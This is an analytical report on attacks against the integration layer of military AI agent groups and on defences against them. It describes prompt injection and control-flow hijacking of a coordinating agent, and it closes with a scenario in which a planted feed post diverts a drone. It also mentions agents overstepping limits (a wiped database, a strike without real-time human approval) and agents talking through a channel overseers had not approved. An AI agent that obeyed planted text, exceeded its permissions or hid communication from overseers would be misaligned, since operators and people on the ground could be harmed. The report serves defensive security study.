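# Attacks on the integration layer of military AI agent groups, and defences against them

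## Military groups of AI agents and what connects them

A military group of AI agents is a set of software agents, sensors, vehicles and weapons that share data and take tasks from a common coordinating component. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions, whether it runs on a headquarters server or aboard a drone. One agent may search intelligence reports while another steers a vehicle. The integration layer connects the members of the group. It consists of the coordinating component, the message links, the shared data, and the services that check who may do what. Armed forces are building this layer because people using separate tools have to transfer information between them by hand. The layer also gives an enemy a new target, since interfering with it can affect many members at once.

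"AI battle group" is an informal label for such a force. The word "battlegroup" already has an established military meaning unrelated to software. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a battlegroup as a tactical team of about 600 to 1,200 troops that combines different military capabilities under one commander, who is responsible for its successes and failures. The article also discusses a hypothetical AI adviser to the commander, but the battlegroup is still made up of people. The Pentagon and Army announcements of the programmes below do not use "AI battle group". Some doctrine manual may use the phrase, but readers cannot assume it has an official definition.

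### Systems in use and under test

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, launched a project called Agent Network. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that individual units need not build stand-alone tools. They will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and within seconds turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Lumbra,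 which makes software for coordinating agents, and Palantir, whose command-and-control software underpins the Maven Smart System.

The existing Maven platform combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September.

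The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Five months earlier, in the strategy that created the project, the Department of War (2026) had given it a wider-sounding remit: battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) The two statements are compatible if agents assist at each step and people make the choices. But the limit on Agent Network only covers who decides, and a commander who picks among options that agents have assembled still depends on the data those agents read. The department promises testing and oversight, though its release contains no technical account of what would stop an agent from exceeding the limit.

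Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, crediting Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 conflict with Iran. That averages about 340 a day. The figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it suggests that a person can approve a target without carefully and independently checking it.

The agents themselves are also hard to keep track of. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the department's GenAI.mil platform had deployed over 60,000 agents. His examples were desk work, such as searching the US Code, so most of the agents presumably have little to do with weapons. Still, Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a defence intelligence security official with no direct tie to Agent Network described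 monitoring every agent's performance as a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Agent Network works on information, while Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has connected agents to moving vehicles. In February 2026 it published a demonstration of its Fury Orchestrator running one ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to Scout AI (2026), a commander gave the goal in plain language and approved the orchestrator's plan before it was carried out. The orchestrator then assigned each vehicle its task, merged telemetry, video and command data into a live common picture, and redirected the other vehicles when one drone identified the target.

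Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* relays Wired's report on what appears to be the same test, in more technical detail. A model with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters aboard the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the driving and flight-control software. One drone then destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. According to Jacobs, the system did this without real-time human intervention.

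The company and Jacobs disagree about whether a human was in the loop. Both can be right if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody separately approved the strike. A person who approves only the plan has no chance to catch a false report that arrives later. The demonstration is weak evidence because it was one vendor's test, neither account mentions anyone attacking the software, and the company estimates that deployment is at least a year of development away. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States must use AI in defence to keep up with its rivals, but warns that it is hard to confirm that such models are dependable and secure.

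The Pentagon wants more products of this kind, and in January 2026 it opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a layer that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into actions by a mixed fleet of machines. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department announced in November that the programme had advanced, but that it will publish results only when the challenge ends. So outsiders can't yet judge how well any entrant performs, including under attack.

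The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a platform on which a group of agents could run, rather than a group itself. It is meant to let commanders make more, better and faster decisions than the enemy. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport, which moves the data; infrastructure, which supplies the computing; the data itself; and the applications that soldiers use. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces separate older systems for functions such as artillery fire, logistics and airspace with unified data across all of them.

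NGC2's data layer is one of the most concrete public examples of an integration layer. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril, a defence technology company, in charge of a common version of this layer for the two divisions testing the system. Anduril and Palantir provide a data mesh, which lets computers from the front line to the cloud share data without one central store. A third company, Raft, provides the registries that list which data and services exist, and the tools that convert and combine data from different sources. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) gives these details and also mentions a May exercise in which troops fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks, but it gives no results for those attacks.

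About 10,000 soldiers took part in the main trial in the Mojave Desert that July. The Army declared NGC2 ready to scale, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some of it might not move forward. The commander of the division that used the system called it "functional but not optimized" (Army Times, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). A 2025 Army memo had raised sharper concerns about the early prototype's security, which are covered with the attack points in the next section.

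### The parts of the integration layer

A member is any agent, sensor or weapon that sends to or receives from the integration layer. An effector is a member, such as an interceptor or a jammer, that acts physically or electronically on a target.

The coordinating agent, which software papers call the orchestrator, divides a mission into tasks, assigns them to members and combines the results. If a drone runs low on battery, for example, the orchestrator should give its patrol sector to a neighbouring drone and tell the commander. In Scout AI's design, the orchestrator also enforces timing, priorities and operational authorities across the fleet, so much of the group's control depends on one component.

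A language model that drives an agent receives its standing instructions, incoming messages and tool descriptions as a single text. It responds with more text. When part of that response is formatted as a tool request, ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next round. Scout AI's orchestrator follows this pattern with vehicles. It reads each vehicle's documentation and tool definitions, then writes structured instructions in the format that the vehicle's software accepts.

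Message links carry reports, tasks and acknowledgements between members over radio, satellite or cable. A working link delivers each message complete, on time and to the right recipient. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages. An authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes with a secret key, lets the recipient check that the message came from a holder of that key and that nobody altered it on the way. The tag does not show whether the contents are true, so a drone with a valid key and a faulty camera can send incorrect reports that pass the check.

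Shared data includes maps, plans and, most importantly, the shared picture, which records where friendly, hostile and unknown objects are. A fusion service builds this picture from many members' reports. Each entry, called a track, gives one object's estimated position, speed and identity, and the time of the last update. When the system works correctly, every member uses the same up-to-date picture, and two drones that spot the same aircraft produce a single track.

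An identity service ties each member of the group to a credential, so that a newly launched drone can prove which drone it is. A permission service holds the rules on what each identity may read, change or command. For instance, a sensor drone may submit detections but may not order a launch.

Data crosses a trust boundary wherever it passes from a less trusted component to a more trusted one, and something should check it at each such point. People who argue for joining systems together tend to overlook this. Krokowski (2025), in *Stove-Piped Systems Will Strangle Advanced AI in the Cradle*, argues that closed, proprietary systems would leave operators connecting one model's output to another's by hand while an enemy drone swarm approaches, and that open standards would let agents do it in time. He is a director at Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that has a commercial interest in the answer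 and whose venture arm has invested in Scout AI. His point about time is hard to dismiss, but every connection that saves an operator a step also removes a chance for a person to notice odd data, and adds a boundary where software must check the data instead.

### A base-defence group

Krokowski's scenario is an island base under attack by air and sea drones. The example here is a smaller, imaginary group, which is easier to follow. Four sensor drones, S1 to S4, patrol around an air base. A fusion service on the base keeps the track list. A coordinating agent, which runs on a language model, reads that list and assigns tasks. Two interceptors wait on launch rails, and a human commander must approve every engagement, which is stricter than approving a plan at the outset. The numbers below are illustrative.

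S1's infrared camera detects a warm object flying low, 3,000 metres from the base. Software on the drone classifies it as a small aircraft and sends a report with its position, a likely error of 30 metres, the time and S1's authentication tag. The fusion service checks the tag, finds no existing track that matches the report, and opens a provisional one.

At the same moment S2 reports an object in the same direction at 3,060 metres, with a likely error of 60 metres. The gap between the two reports is small compared with their errors, so the fusion service treats them as one object and combines them. A standard method weights each report by one over the square of its error. Here the weights are 1/900 and 1/3,600, a ratio of four to one, so the combined distance is 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 3,060 = 3,012 metres. The combined estimate has an error of about 27 metres, smaller than that of either report.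 This improvement assumes that the drones' errors are independent and that each drone reports its own accuracy correctly.

No friendly flight matches the track, so the fusion service marks it as unknown. The coordinating agent reads the new entry and sends S3 for a closer look. S3's image fits a known type of attack drone, and the label changes to suspected hostile. The object is flying at 40 metres per second, so the base had about 75 seconds from the first detection, and some of that time has passed. The coordinating agent checks both interceptors, proposes launching one and holding the other in reserve, and shows the commander the track, the image, the drones that contributed and the time remaining.

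The commander approves. The permission service confirms that the approval came from the commander's account and applies to this track. The first interceptor then launches and steers using updates from the track list. S4 films the result, and the fusion service closes the track.

The commander never saw the aircraft and based the approval on three drones' reports, a calculation, a label and a recommendation, all of which came through the integration layer.

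### What an attacker wants, and where the attacker starts

In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory expect an enemy to observe and jam the communications of networked military machines, feed the machines misleading information, physically destroy them and, "perhaps, most dangerously", infect them with malware. The chapter predates today's language-model agents, but the list holds up well, and for attacks on an integration layer it can be reduced to four aims.

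An attacker may want to deny, which means stopping the group from working or slowing it until its work is useless. When only 75 seconds are available, a one-minute delay does nearly as much harm to the base as a complete outage. An attacker may instead want to deceive the group so that it acts on false information. For example, the track list might show an aircraft that isn't there, which wastes an interceptor, or label a real attacker as friendly. An attacker who wants control makes a member do what the attacker chooses, for example by making the coordinating agent send S3 away from the sector that matters. An attacker who wants only to learn reads the patrol routes, the number of interceptors or the evidence that usually persuades the commander, and may leave no trace in the group's behaviour. One aim often serves another, since an attacker who has learned how the fusion service matches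 reports can deceive it more easily.

How much of this is feasible depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker outside the network has no account or key, but can still jam radio links, listen for transmissions, fly decoys or shoot at the drones. A second kind of attacker can't log in either, but controls data that a member reads, such as a document in a feed that the coordinating agent searches. A language model receives instructions and data in the same body of text, so it may treat planted content as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. A third kind of attacker controls a member, for example through malware on S2 or by capturing it with its keys still usable. S2's reports then still carry valid tags, so the fusion service accepts them. These categories overlap somewhat, since a decoy in front of a camera is also data that a member reads, but Kott and Stump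 make much the same distinction between deception by malware on friendly machines and false information that the enemy inserts into the environment.

A component is compromised when an attacker controls or steers its behaviour, in whole or in part. Accidental failure can look the same from outside. If S2 has a dirty lens, it will report aircraft in the wrong place. Language-model agents also fail without an enemy's involvement. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live production database. An attacker, however, causes errors for a purpose, and can time S2's errors for the night of a raid or coordinate them with errors in S3. Errors from a dirty lens would line up that way only by chance. A compromised S2 can report accurately for weeks and then send one false report, or it can send different false reports to different members of the group,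 which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

Jamming disrupts the link without compromising the member, so reports reach the base garbled or not at all, and its software can at least detect the gap. Changing frequency may restore the link, and comparing several sensors will usually expose a dirty lens, but neither remedy is reliable against a compromised member that sends false reports with a valid key. In the first seconds, though, the commander may see a track flicker and disappear in all three cases. An attacker can also combine the methods by jamming S1, S3 and S4 so that the compromised S2 is the only source left.

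## Where the integration layer can be attacked

An attacker can reach the base-defence group through at least seven surfaces, each a trust boundary. For each surface, the table lists what crosses it, what the check there should do, and what an attacker gains if the check is missing.

| Surface | What crosses the trust boundary | Check that should happen there | What an attacker gains without it |
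|---|---|---|---|
| Radio links and message middleware | Reports from the drones; orders to drones and interceptors | Verify the sender's tag and reject old or repeated messages before acting on the contents | Can insert or repeat reports and orders |
| Identity and permission services | A claim to be S2 or the commander, with a request to do something | Match the claim to a credential that only that member holds, then compare the request with what its role allows | Can act as that member in every later exchange |
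| Shared data store | New tracks, changed labels, patrol plans | Confirm that this member may change this entry, compare it with other sensors, and log the change | One false entry reaches every member that uses the picture |
| Content the coordinating agent reads | Intelligence documents, notes on tracks, results from tools | Treat the content as data, and limit what the agent can do after reading it | Can steer tasks without logging in |
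| Third-party applications and updates | Vendors' code and each new version of it | Verify who published the code, examine it, and run it with narrow access | Runs code inside the network with the application's access |
| Agent memory | Notes that the coordinating agent saves one night and reads on another | Record where each note came from and check it again before use | Keeps influencing the agent after the original access ends |
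| Commander's display | The track, image, sources and recommendation; the approval on its way back | Show the source and age of the data, and tie the approval to one track and one action | Obtains approval on false grounds, or reuses a real approval |

Engineers have long experience with the checks in the first two rows, which test whether an authentication tag matches. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a sentence in an intelligence report is information or a disguised instruction, so the check on such reports also has to limit the damage from any instructions it misses.

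### Radio links and message middleware

Many small drones exchange commands and telemetry in a format called MAVLink, which the two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), version 1 has no authentication or encryption, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can send a drone commands. Version 2 lets senders sign their messages, but signing is optional, does not encrypt them, and requires every device in the network to hold the same secret key. Few operators seem to have turned on signing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) attributes the limited adoption to hardware and performance constraints.

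*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that Kwon and colleagues confirmed in tests that a remote attacker could use unprotected MAVLink messages to disable a drone's mission or make it hover in place. The findings concern an open protocol, not any particular weapon. A military drone may carry MAVLink inside a separately encrypted radio link, which would shut out an attacker without the key.

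The shared key matters more once the attacker has captured a drone. If all the drones at the base signed with one key, the fusion service could tell that some member had sent a report, but not which one. An attacker who captured S2 with its key intact could then send reports as S1, or orders as the base.

Robots with many components often use middleware, software that sits between the applications and the network and delivers the applications' messages. Much published research concerns ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open-source framework that *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the de facto standard for building robot software. By default, ROS 2 sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that originated partly in aerospace and defence. *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* (Mayoral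 Vilches) lists military tanks and frigates among the machines that use DDS.

With DDS, S1 would publish its detections under a named topic and the fusion service would subscribe to that topic, without either needing the other's network address. The middleware pairs them because the topic name and data type match, so nothing establishes who the publisher is unless the designers also turn on the middleware's security features. On timing, Lee and colleagues point out that a DDS deadline setting can signal that a message is late but does not make it arrive on time. When the base has 75 seconds, some other part of the system has to decide what to do about a late report.

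Mayoral Vilches and researchers at the security company Trend Micro found 13 flaws in the six most common DDS products and one more in the standard itself. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published the details in November 2021. Eight of the flaws listed in CISA's *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021) came from mishandling malformed data or miscalculating how much memory a message needed, and the worst of these could let an attacker run code on the device. The other five let an attacker use a crafted packet to flood a target with unwanted traffic. CISA knew of no public exploits for any of the listed flaws.

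Five of the six vendors issued patches or corrected versions. The sixth, Gurum Networks, did not respond to CISA, which listed every version of its product as affected. Trend Micro says the vendors patched or mitigated every flaw, so it is unclear whether Gurum's product was fixed. The other vendors' fixes have been available for years, but they protect a vehicle only if someone has installed them on it. ROS 2 users can also replace DDS with Zenoh, other middleware that the project gave its highest level of support in 2025. Switching would remove the bugs specific to DDS products, but Zenoh would need its own security analysis.

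### Identity and permission services

ROS 2 has a security module, SROS2, that authenticates components and restricts what each may send and receive. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote a formal model of SROS2's communications and tested it with a model checker, a program that searches for states in which a system breaks its rules. They found four vulnerabilities, which they set out to validate in simulation.

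One remedy they proposed was certificate revocation, which withdraws a credential before it expires. The ROS 2 project added it to its development version in July 2022 and planned to include it in the next stable release. Without revocation, the operators at the base could know that the enemy had captured S2 and still have no quick way to make the other members reject S2's certificate.

Credentials are also a weak point when many machines share the same one. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree. Each Boston Dynamics Spot has its own cryptographic key, so an attacker who extracts one gets the key to only that robot, whereas Unitree's robots have had credential weaknesses across entire fleets.

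Soldiers, though, need to get into the system quickly. In an early version of the Army's NGC2 software, they had to enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, commanders pushed the vendors to replace this with a single login and keep further controls in the background. This seems sensible, since soldiers will find ways around a login they can't use. But if an enemy seizes a tablet whose owner has already logged in, the background controls and the permission service have to limit what they can do with it.

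### Shared data, documents and memory

The track list takes entries from four drones and serves them to the whole group. S2 should be able to add its own detections, but not to delete S1's or relabel a track as friendly. The software that enforces these limits also needs testing. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi devised attacks that gave one party in a shared system extra privileges or leaked information. Even perfect enforcement would not stop S2 from submitting a false detection.

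It is harder to protect the coordinating agent from what it reads. Designers normally rank the sources of an agent's instructions, with the developer first, then the operator, the user and the environment, which is whatever the agent comes across while it works. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that most agents fail to enforce this ranking and treat retrieved documents and tool results as if they carried authority. Chu traces every attack on tool use in the survey to that failure. At the base, a note attached to a track is part of the environment, so it ranks last. If the note contains a sentence phrased as an order, the coordinating agent should treat the sentence as part of the note and continue its current task.

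An attack through an agent's memory can take effect long after the attacker plants it. Suppose a planted document leads the coordinating agent to save a note that slow objects from the north are usually birds. Weeks later the agent reads the note and leaves a drone unexamined. Both the save and the read look ordinary in the log, so a reviewer who looks at only one of those nights has little reason for suspicion. Reviewers therefore have to trace each note from its source to its use.

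Researchers have studied slow attacks of this sort much less than immediate ones, especially outside memory. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they cover and the delay between planting an attack and its effect. Some papers fit in several places, so there were 144 entries. Only nine of these, about 6%, covered cross-session or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, the software supply chain or governance. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested such delayed attacks on any part of the system. Chu did the sorting alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one, but such errors would not change the general pattern.

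### The commander's display

At the display, data passes from software to a person. Defences here are less mature than those on the radio links. Sabouri's survey rated defences on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. Communication protections scored 7 to 9, while defences for the robot's perception and the operator's interface scored 3 to 5. The ratings are for teleoperated walking robots, and much of the survey's evidence comes from cars, drones and industrial machines, so they are a rough guide to a command post.

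A display can mislead even when everything it shows is true. If it shows three matching reports but not that all three passed through the same relay drone, the commander will be more confident than the evidence justifies. Axios reports that some soldiers testing NGC2 kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. People can also check the screen against a separate map, provided they update the map from a different source.

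### Whether the weakness lies in the connection or the agent

Every component at the base can do its job correctly while the group fails. If a captured S2 sends a false position, the fusion service, the coordinating agent and the permission service can all handle it as designed. The group lacks a rule for when S2's key should stop being valid, and no member's software contains one.

Chu offers a more formal version of this argument. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, its use of tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of installed software, and governance. Each has its own trust boundary and its own kind of data. Now take a defence that reads data from only one layer, and an attack whose payload appears only in another. Chu's proposition is that

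Pr(detection with the defence) = Pr(detection without the defence).

A filter that checks the format of tool results does not protect against a forged message between two agents, because such messages do not pass through it.

Under those conditions the proposition is close to true by definition, and the conditions are stricter than Chu suggests. The proof assumes that a payload in one layer changes nothing that another layer's defence can observe, but effects do spread between layers. If a poisoned memory leads the coordinating agent to request a launch without approval, the permission service can prevent the harm by refusing the request, even though it never saw the memory. Chu is right that each surface needs its own check, but a strict check close to the interceptors can compensate for several weaker ones further away.

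Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They acknowledge that the structure of such systems permits the dangers they describe, but that these dangers have not yet been widely observed in practice.

These claims can go too far, as eight of the 13 DDS flaws show. Those eight were mistakes in how individual products handled data, so they would disappear if every member of the group were replaced with a version free of programming errors, even if the connections and rules stayed the same. The malicious message would still arrive over the network, but it would do nothing. Hardening each member is enough to fix these flaws, and redesigning the integration layer to address them would waste effort.

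The flooding flaws are less clear-cut, because four of the products had the same weakness, which suggests a problem in the rules they all followed as well as in their code. CISA traced one vulnerability to the DDS standard, so even a product that implemented the standard correctly would have it. The vendor RTI referred customers to the secure edition of its product, as well as to a patch, for its flooding flaw.

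DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made much progress towards building the error-free member through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. HACMS used an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, which kept an exploit in one program from affecting another. Researchers also wrote a drone autopilot, SMACCMPilot, that accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that a correctly formatted command can still do harm if the protocol allows it. At the base, even a perfectly built S3 would obey such an order to move away from the threatened sector.

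One answer is to check the sequence of messages as well as each message. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) presents software that checks messages against a specification of how the controller and the drone may communicate, while the system is running. The specification covers a substantial part of MAVLink, which has more than 200 message types, and the paper works through three case studies of real safety and security problems. This kind of check can enforce only the rules its designers thought to include. If those rules allow the base to reassign S3, the software will accept the reassignment tonight, even though the timing is bad.

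### Third-party applications and the NGC2 memo

An outside application brings someone else's code into the group, and secure credentials in the rest of the group may not protect against it. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on an autonomous vehicle with ROS 2's security switched on. A tampered third-party package exposed the vehicle's stored keys, and an attacker with those keys can send messages that other members accept as genuine.

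The best-documented military case is NGC2, the Army command platform introduced in the previous section. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and advertised that it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo criticising the prototype's security. The trade publication Breaking Defense first reported the memo. Chiulli was responsible for authorising the prototype, so his criticism carries unusual weight.

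*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the memo. Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did, so the Army would have struggled to discover misuse afterwards. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment, some of which might have been harmless.

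Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as very high risk because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain "persistent undetectable access". In the memo, Chiulli also criticised how the programme was being run. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

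Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and mitigate the weaknesses.

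All three replies may be accurate. Early prototypes often have serious flaws, and security reviews are meant to find them before fielding. But Palantir's answer covers one product, while Chiulli's main complaints were about the assembled system: who could see what, who kept records, and who had examined the applications it hosted. The first two problems could remain even if every product had passed its own inspection. The claim that the problems were fixed also comes from organisations with a stake in the programme, and BNN Bloomberg mentions no independent retest.

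NGC2 continued after the memo but remained under scrutiny. In October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army communications and networks, called data "the new ammunition". GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that he and other leaders presented data security and identity management as central to the system. That December, Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's funding until it had sufficient proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

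By July 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who leads the Army's command and control modernisation, told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Rey said security teams keep scanning the software afterwards. Axios also reports that the Army excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements, and that the platform automatically quarantined one application that behaved unusually during testing. If these checks are carried out as described, they answer the memo's complaint about unassessed applications. Officials told Axios much less about whether users can still see data they don't need, or whether the system now logs what users do.

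Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, has since taken charge of Project Gatekeeper, which the Army launched on 23 October 2026. It lets companies submit code to an isolated environment for automated checks, even before they have a contract. DefenseScoop's *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that AI does the vetting and that officials want to cut the wait from months to minutes. Chiulli argued that without the project, the Army would not know how vendors' code reaches its networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*, the platform looks for vulnerabilities, checks compliance with security requirements, suggests repairs and produces documents that help officials decide whether to allow the software onto a network.

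Faster review should give people fewer reasons to skip it. But Gatekeeper examines an application before it joins the system, and many of the security problems at a trust boundary arise later. An application with flawless code can still pass a planted document to a coordinating agent, or show a classified report to the wrong person if the platform does not check permissions. Neither article gives a figure for how often the scans miss a flaw, and an application with a missed flaw would enter the system with the Army's approval.

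Meanwhile, the Army has more and more to check. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build more NGC2 applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). III Armored Corps had already begun replacing an older network with NGC2 (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

### Channels missing from the diagram

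The table covers only the connections that the base's designers know about, and there may be others. Sabouri describes a 2025 discovery that Unitree's robots kept connections open to the manufacturer's servers through a remote-access service, which created a possible way in that operators didn't know about. In July 2026 an investigation at the AI company OpenAI found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned channel. War on the Rocks reports that the traffic had been visible inside the company since May, but nobody had understood its significance. To find such a channel at the base, the operators would have to compare the traffic they observe with the connections they approved, and investigate any traffic that doesn't match.

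## Misdirecting the coordinating agent

An attacker with no account on the base's network may still be able to write something that a member of the group reads, such as a post in an intelligence feed. If that text changes which member the coordinating agent calls next, or what it asks that member to do, the attack is called control-flow hijacking. The attacker needs no key and no malware on any drone, because the coordinating agent issues the changed orders with its own valid credentials.

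An attacker could try to steer several of the coordinating agent's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five: when to start another agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. At the base, these would be launching a spare drone, sending S3 rather than S4, choosing what to tell S3, merging S3's findings with other reports, and deciding that no second look is needed. An attacker who makes the coordinating agent stop too early can prevent a second look at an aircraft without changing the track list.

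### How it differs from jailbreaking and ordinary injection

Control-flow hijacking usually starts with the same kind of planted text as prompt injection against a single model, but the damage appears in what other members of the agent group do. In the single-model attack, the user is the victim, and the model that reads the planted text gives a bad answer or misuses one of its own tools. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and keeps rewording a request until the model produces content that its developer trained it to refuse.

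*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced the term for groups of language-model agents. The paper distinguishes the data that agents produce, such as file contents, from the metadata they use to decide what happens next, such as error messages and progress reports. A group can't work without metadata. If S3 reports a low battery, the coordinating agent should send another drone, so a false low-battery report will also make it send one.

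Their formal definition treats a run as a chain of actions in which each output helps to determine the next action:

a₁ → a₂ → … → aₖ(d′) → aₖ₊₁ → … → aₙ

Here d′ is the tainted document, which some agent reads at step k. The hijacking succeeds if all actions after step k, through to the end of the run, are the ones the attacker specified. This standard is stricter than an attacker at the base might need, since changing one assignment for a few minutes could be enough, even if the group then returned to normal.

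Hijacking overlaps with ordinary injection, and Triedman and colleagues acknowledge that the planted inputs are similar. The separate name is still useful because it helps defenders remember to examine why the coordinating agent called particular agents in a particular order. A reviewer who checks only whether each agent's answer was sensible may never do so.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user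 did not have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the operators and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use when writing a file. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files could keep growing. The programmers' code was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

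The coordinating agent at the base is in the same position as the compiler. It has the commander's permission to move four drones, and it reads text from people who have no such permission. If a sentence in someone's report leads it to redirect S3, the order goes out under the commander's authority.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection may be harder to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never treats that text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David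 C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit the damage a confused model can do, or not use one where they can't accept the remaining risk.

### A false errand for S3

Suppose the base-defence group has one more member, a document agent that reads outside reports and writes short summaries for the coordinating agent. One of its sources is a regional feed where local observers post sightings, and the attacker has an account on that feed.

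The attacker posts a believable report about small boats. Part of it imitates a routine status notice from the base's own sensors and lists a visual check of the northern sector as still needed. The document agent condenses the post into two lines, one about the boats and one listing the northern check as outstanding. To keep the summary short, it leaves out that both lines came from an outside post.

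The summary reaches the coordinating agent with the document agent's valid authentication tag. The line about the northern sector now looks like a routine internal note about an outstanding check, which is an ordinary reason to move a drone. S3 is closest and has enough battery, so the coordinating agent sends it north. The permission service confirms that the coordinating agent may assign patrols. S3 has seen neither the post nor the summary, and it follows the order because it is correctly formatted and comes from the right sender. Nobody asks the commander, who approves engagements but not patrol changes.

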